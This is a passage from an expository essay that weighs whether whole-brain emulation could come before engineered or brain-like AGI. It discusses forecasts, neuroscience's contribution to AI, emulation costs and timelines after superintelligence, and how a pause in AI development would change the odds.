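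Another workshop considered the question after the 2011 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI. Participants put the chance of a good outcome at only about 14% if engineered AI came first. Even so, their collective best guess was that humanity should not accelerate emulation-related technology, mainly because that would, if anything, bring superintelligent machines sooner. They also thought brain-like AI would probably arrive before emulation.

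One reader of the workshop's report doubted this. He suggested that even with a good model of a neuron, brain-like AI might be about as far away as engineered AI was when the transistor was invented. Another reader replied that neurons, unlike transistors, evolved to produce intelligence, and that the brain is a working example of how to connect them.

Bostrom (2014), in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, expected emulation research to produce a crude emulation with a distorted, "human-ish" mind before a faithful copy of a person. Even earlier, he thought, the research "would probably spill over into neuromorphic AI". But he also thought that brain-like AI would require someone to work out the brain's basic computational principles, whereas emulation would need no deep theoretical breakthrough. If so, emulation could arrive without the insight that brain-like AI needs,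 so spillover is likely but not inevitable.

Byrnes argues in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023) that emulation needs those principles too. Nobody can measure and simulate everything inside every cell, so researchers have to decide which details matter, which he thinks they can't do without understanding what the details are for. Anyone who understood the brain that well could also build brain-like AI, and somebody probably would before an emulation was ready.

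The two sides disagree about whether emulation requires understanding how the brain thinks and learns, or only how its parts behave. The fly simulations described earlier give some support to each side. Short reactions emerged from the wiring with little theory, but learning required a rule from earlier experiments and a correction to one class of neurons.

As a rough estimate, the ordering method gives emulation no chance of coming first if Byrnes is right. The chance rises to 1/10 if Byrnes is wrong and brain-like AI needs the shared hardware plus a separate discovery about the brain's principles, because emulation then comes first only if that discovery and engineered AI's algorithms are the last two of the five dates.

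### Would partial brain data help AI?

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in a 2020 online discussion that brain data would improve AI long before anyone completed an emulation. Before scanning a whole human brain, researchers would have to scan many pieces of brain and many smaller animals. He expected AI developers to train networks to imitate the connections and activity in those data, much as they train language models to imitate text. The networks would then start with some of the brain's knowledge and ways of learning.

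As evidence, he noted that artificial networks for vision already resemble parts of the visual cortex in how they respond to images. He also suggested that people would use decades of expensive brain data to improve AI. He thought the resulting AI would arrive "years or decades" before emulation.

The person he was answering had suggested working on scanning but not on neuron models, hoping to advance emulation without helping brain-like AI. Evolution fitted the brain's wiring to the behaviour of real neurons, so the same wiring might be of little use in a network of much simpler artificial ones. But he conceded that training a network to imitate brain activity could get around this, since it wouldn't require copying the wiring.

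Byrnes gives another reason to think scans would help AI only a little. He argues that a connectome of the cortex mostly records what a brain has learned, and reveals the learning algorithm only indirectly. Researchers also already have a huge literature on the cortex's structure. He expects connectomes to be much more useful for the hypothalamus and brainstem, which contain many specialised circuits for drives such as hunger.

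Byrnes therefore sees one way for emulation to arrive soon after brain-like AI. If researchers had complete human connectomes before they understood the brain, a breakthrough in understanding might make both possible at almost the same time. But he lists several reasons why emulation might still take years longer. Engineers could replace any part of the brain they didn't understand with an artificial component, which would be fine for brain-like AI but not for copying a person. The best way to run the brain's algorithms on a chip might also differ from the way neurons run them, in which case emulation would require translating a person's memories into another format.

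Eth drew diagrams of what each route to AGI depends on:

| Route | Main requirements in Eth's diagrams |
|---|---|
| Engineered AI | Hardware, AI research |
| Brain-like AI | Hardware, neuroscience |
| Emulation | Hardware, neuroscience, nanoscale probes |

Hardware is the only requirement that all three routes share. The diagrams alone would imply that emulation could at best tie with brain-like AI, because it needs everything brain-like AI needs, plus probes. But Eth adds that the two need different kinds of neuroscience, with brain-like AI needing more understanding of concepts and emulation more understanding of details.

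Eth recommends developing nanoscale probes because they would help emulation more than brain-like AI, which could use other algorithms in place of poorly understood details of the brain. The probes would also help brain-like AI catch up with engineered AI. Eth thinks this second effect matters less, because he expects emulation and brain-like AI to arrive close together and engineered AI to arrive much earlier or later. For example, a three-year gain would reverse the order of two technologies that were two years apart, but not 20 years apart. By the same reasoning, probes would do little to help emulation overtake engineered AI if engineered AI is decades ahead.

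### Has neuroscience driven recent AI?

In January 2011, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute polled people at a conference on machine intelligence. Of the 32 who answered a question about the first human-level AI, most expected the brain to play some part in it. Eight expected the AI to be very close to biology, and 12 expected it to be inspired by the brain. The other 12 expected it to be entirely artificial.

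The leading AI systems have since developed mostly without new help from neuroscience. An appendix to the LessWrong memo, mostly written by Claude, sorts 20 major advances in AI by how much they drew on neuroscience. Only two drew on it heavily: the original idea of a neural network, from 1958, and convolutional networks for images, from 1989. Five had a weak connection to it. The other 13, including Transformers, diffusion models and backpropagation (the main method for training networks), had no meaningful connection.

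The memo's author estimates that neuroscience speeds up AI progress by about 3% on average, but thinks the most likely figure is zero. On these numbers, spending $100 million on emulation would bring AI forward by about a day.

A single breakthrough could matter more than this average suggests. The memo also considers a 20% chance per decade that AI research gets stuck and neuroscience supplies the missing idea, saving five years. That would save an average of one year per decade, a 10% speed-up. The historical record is also weak evidence about a successful emulation project, because anyone close to emulating a human brain would know far more about brains than past AI researchers could have learned from neuroscience. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) suggests that researchers could still find ways to improve AI in the brain's variety of cells and complex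 networks.

Investors have begun to bet on what emulation research might discover. Deutscher (2026), in *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*, describes a company that plans to study the brain with electron microscopes in its own laboratory and use the findings to build AI. Its funding exceeds ten years of spending on emulation at the rate the memo estimates. Its immediate interest is energy use, since it says a server graphics chip uses about 30 times as much energy as the brain to process information. It reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years. Flourish has yet to show that such discoveries would make AI more capable.

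### Emulation after advanced AI

At present, AI helps neuroscience more than neuroscience helps AI. Mineault (2026), in *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, credits advances in AI for better brain atlases, tools and models. AI that could do most human work could also design experiments, run laboratories and improve simulation software. Scanning, models and computing power might then all be ready within a few years of one another.

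If AI produced emulation, the dates when emulation's three requirements were met would be almost perfectly correlated. Suppose the date for AI has a standard deviation of 15 years, and each requirement is met about a year after AI, give or take six months. Any two of these dates would have a correlation above 0.99, and needing all three requirements rather than just one would delay emulation by only about five months. But emulation would have practically no chance of coming first, because each requirement would probably be met only after AI arrived.

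Salamon raised a version of this idea in her talk. A partial AGI, kept under some control, might produce emulations, which could then help build more sophisticated AGI. Emulation would then arrive before the most powerful AI, but only with the help of the partial AGI.

The LessWrong memo estimates how long emulation would take if superintelligent AI already existed. Its very optimistic estimate is six months, assuming plenty of equipment, simulations that largely work and no failed steps. The author thinks it could easily take more than a year. AI could do the thinking quickly but would still have to wait for physical work.

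Expansion microscopy of a human brain, for example, would involve about 1.2 million cubic-millimetre blocks of tissue. Each block would take four to five days, mostly waiting for chemical reactions, with about an hour and a half of handling. Finishing in a year would require about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 workers, or robots to replace them.

The microscopes are the weakest part of the estimate. The figure of 16,000 depends on the faster optics mentioned earlier, which don't yet have enough resolution to trace the wiring. Manufacturers make only a few hundred research microscopes of this general kind a year, so building 16,000 would require a new industry.

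The time needed to learn how neurons change is also very uncertain. Checking an emulation's long-term behaviour is particularly hard, and a cautious project might emulate monkeys before scanning a person. The wait could therefore be much longer than a year.

On the other hand, superintelligent AI might find a better way to scan brains. The memo's author doubts it, because any method has to extract an enormous amount of information from a brain without losing fine detail, but admits not having looked hard for alternatives. The estimate is best read as the time that known methods would take if nearly everything went well. It also counts from the arrival of superintelligence. AI that could do most human work might arrive earlier, in which case emulation would lag further behind transformative AI.

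Even then, the first emulation would be expensive to run. The memo's central estimate is $8,000 to $40,000 for an hour's worth of human work, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. If computing kept getting ten times cheaper every 5.8 years, an emulation would match the professional's rate in about 9 to 13 years, but AI workers would be getting cheaper too.

A smaller neural network trained to imitate an emulation might cut the cost sooner. The author thinks such a network could imitate a person's responses over a few seconds, but doubts it would capture how their memories and beliefs change over months or years. This limitation might not matter to an employer who only wanted the work done, but by then ordinary AI could probably do the same work for less.

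The memo concludes that emulation will probably arrive too late to matter in the transition to advanced AI. Its author expects AGI within 20 years, probably within 5 to 10, and thinks emulations would be useful after that only for purposes that require a human mind.

### What a long pause would change

A long pause in AI development would give emulation its best chance of coming first. Foresight Institute's *Foresight Neurotech Workshop 2023* (2023) lists three conditions for deliberately putting emulation ahead of AGI. AGI must not be very close, a concerted effort must be able to speed up emulation significantly, and the effort must not create other risks or ethical problems. A pause could satisfy the first condition but would not help with the other two.

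In the previous section's invented example, where AI's requirements were expected 20 years before emulation's, emulation had a 7% chance of coming first. A pause that delayed AI without affecting emulation would change the odds as follows:

| Length of pause | Chance that emulation comes first |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| 10 years | 20% |
| 20 years | 40% |
| 30 years | 64% |

In practice, a pause in AI development would probably slow emulation too, because emulation researchers rely on AI to trace neurons and fit models, and spending by AI companies funds much of the progress in chips. If emulation were delayed half as long as AI, a 20-year pause would raise its chance of arriving first to only 20%.

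The pause would also have to cover brain-like AI. Otherwise, companies that could no longer train larger language models might turn to neuroscience, and a well-funded emulation project would give them more research to use. Byrnes thinks emulation could come first if the project were perfectly secret and had unlimited time before any other form of AGI arrived. A project that needed thousands of microscopes and people from many fields would be hard to keep secret for decades.

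The pause could also end too soon. If it had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have only a 28% chance of lasting 25 years. If research done beforehand cut the time emulation needed from 25 years to 20, the chance of finishing before the pause collapsed would rise to 36%.

The LessWrong memo considers a later pause, in which governments halt further development after AGI exists but still let people use it to build emulations. The work might then take about a year. Suppose the pause has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, emulation needs T months, and earlier research has saved Δ months. The chance that the saved time makes the difference is roughly

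h × Δ × e^(−hT)

This is largest when h = 1/T, where it equals Δ / (e × T). The memo estimates that spending $100 million before AGI would save only about 0.3 months, because advanced AI could redo most of the work quickly. With T at 12 months, the spending would change the outcome at most 0.9% of the time. The memo also gives only a 1% chance both that governments would agree on such a pause and that emulations would be useful enough to justify waiting for them.
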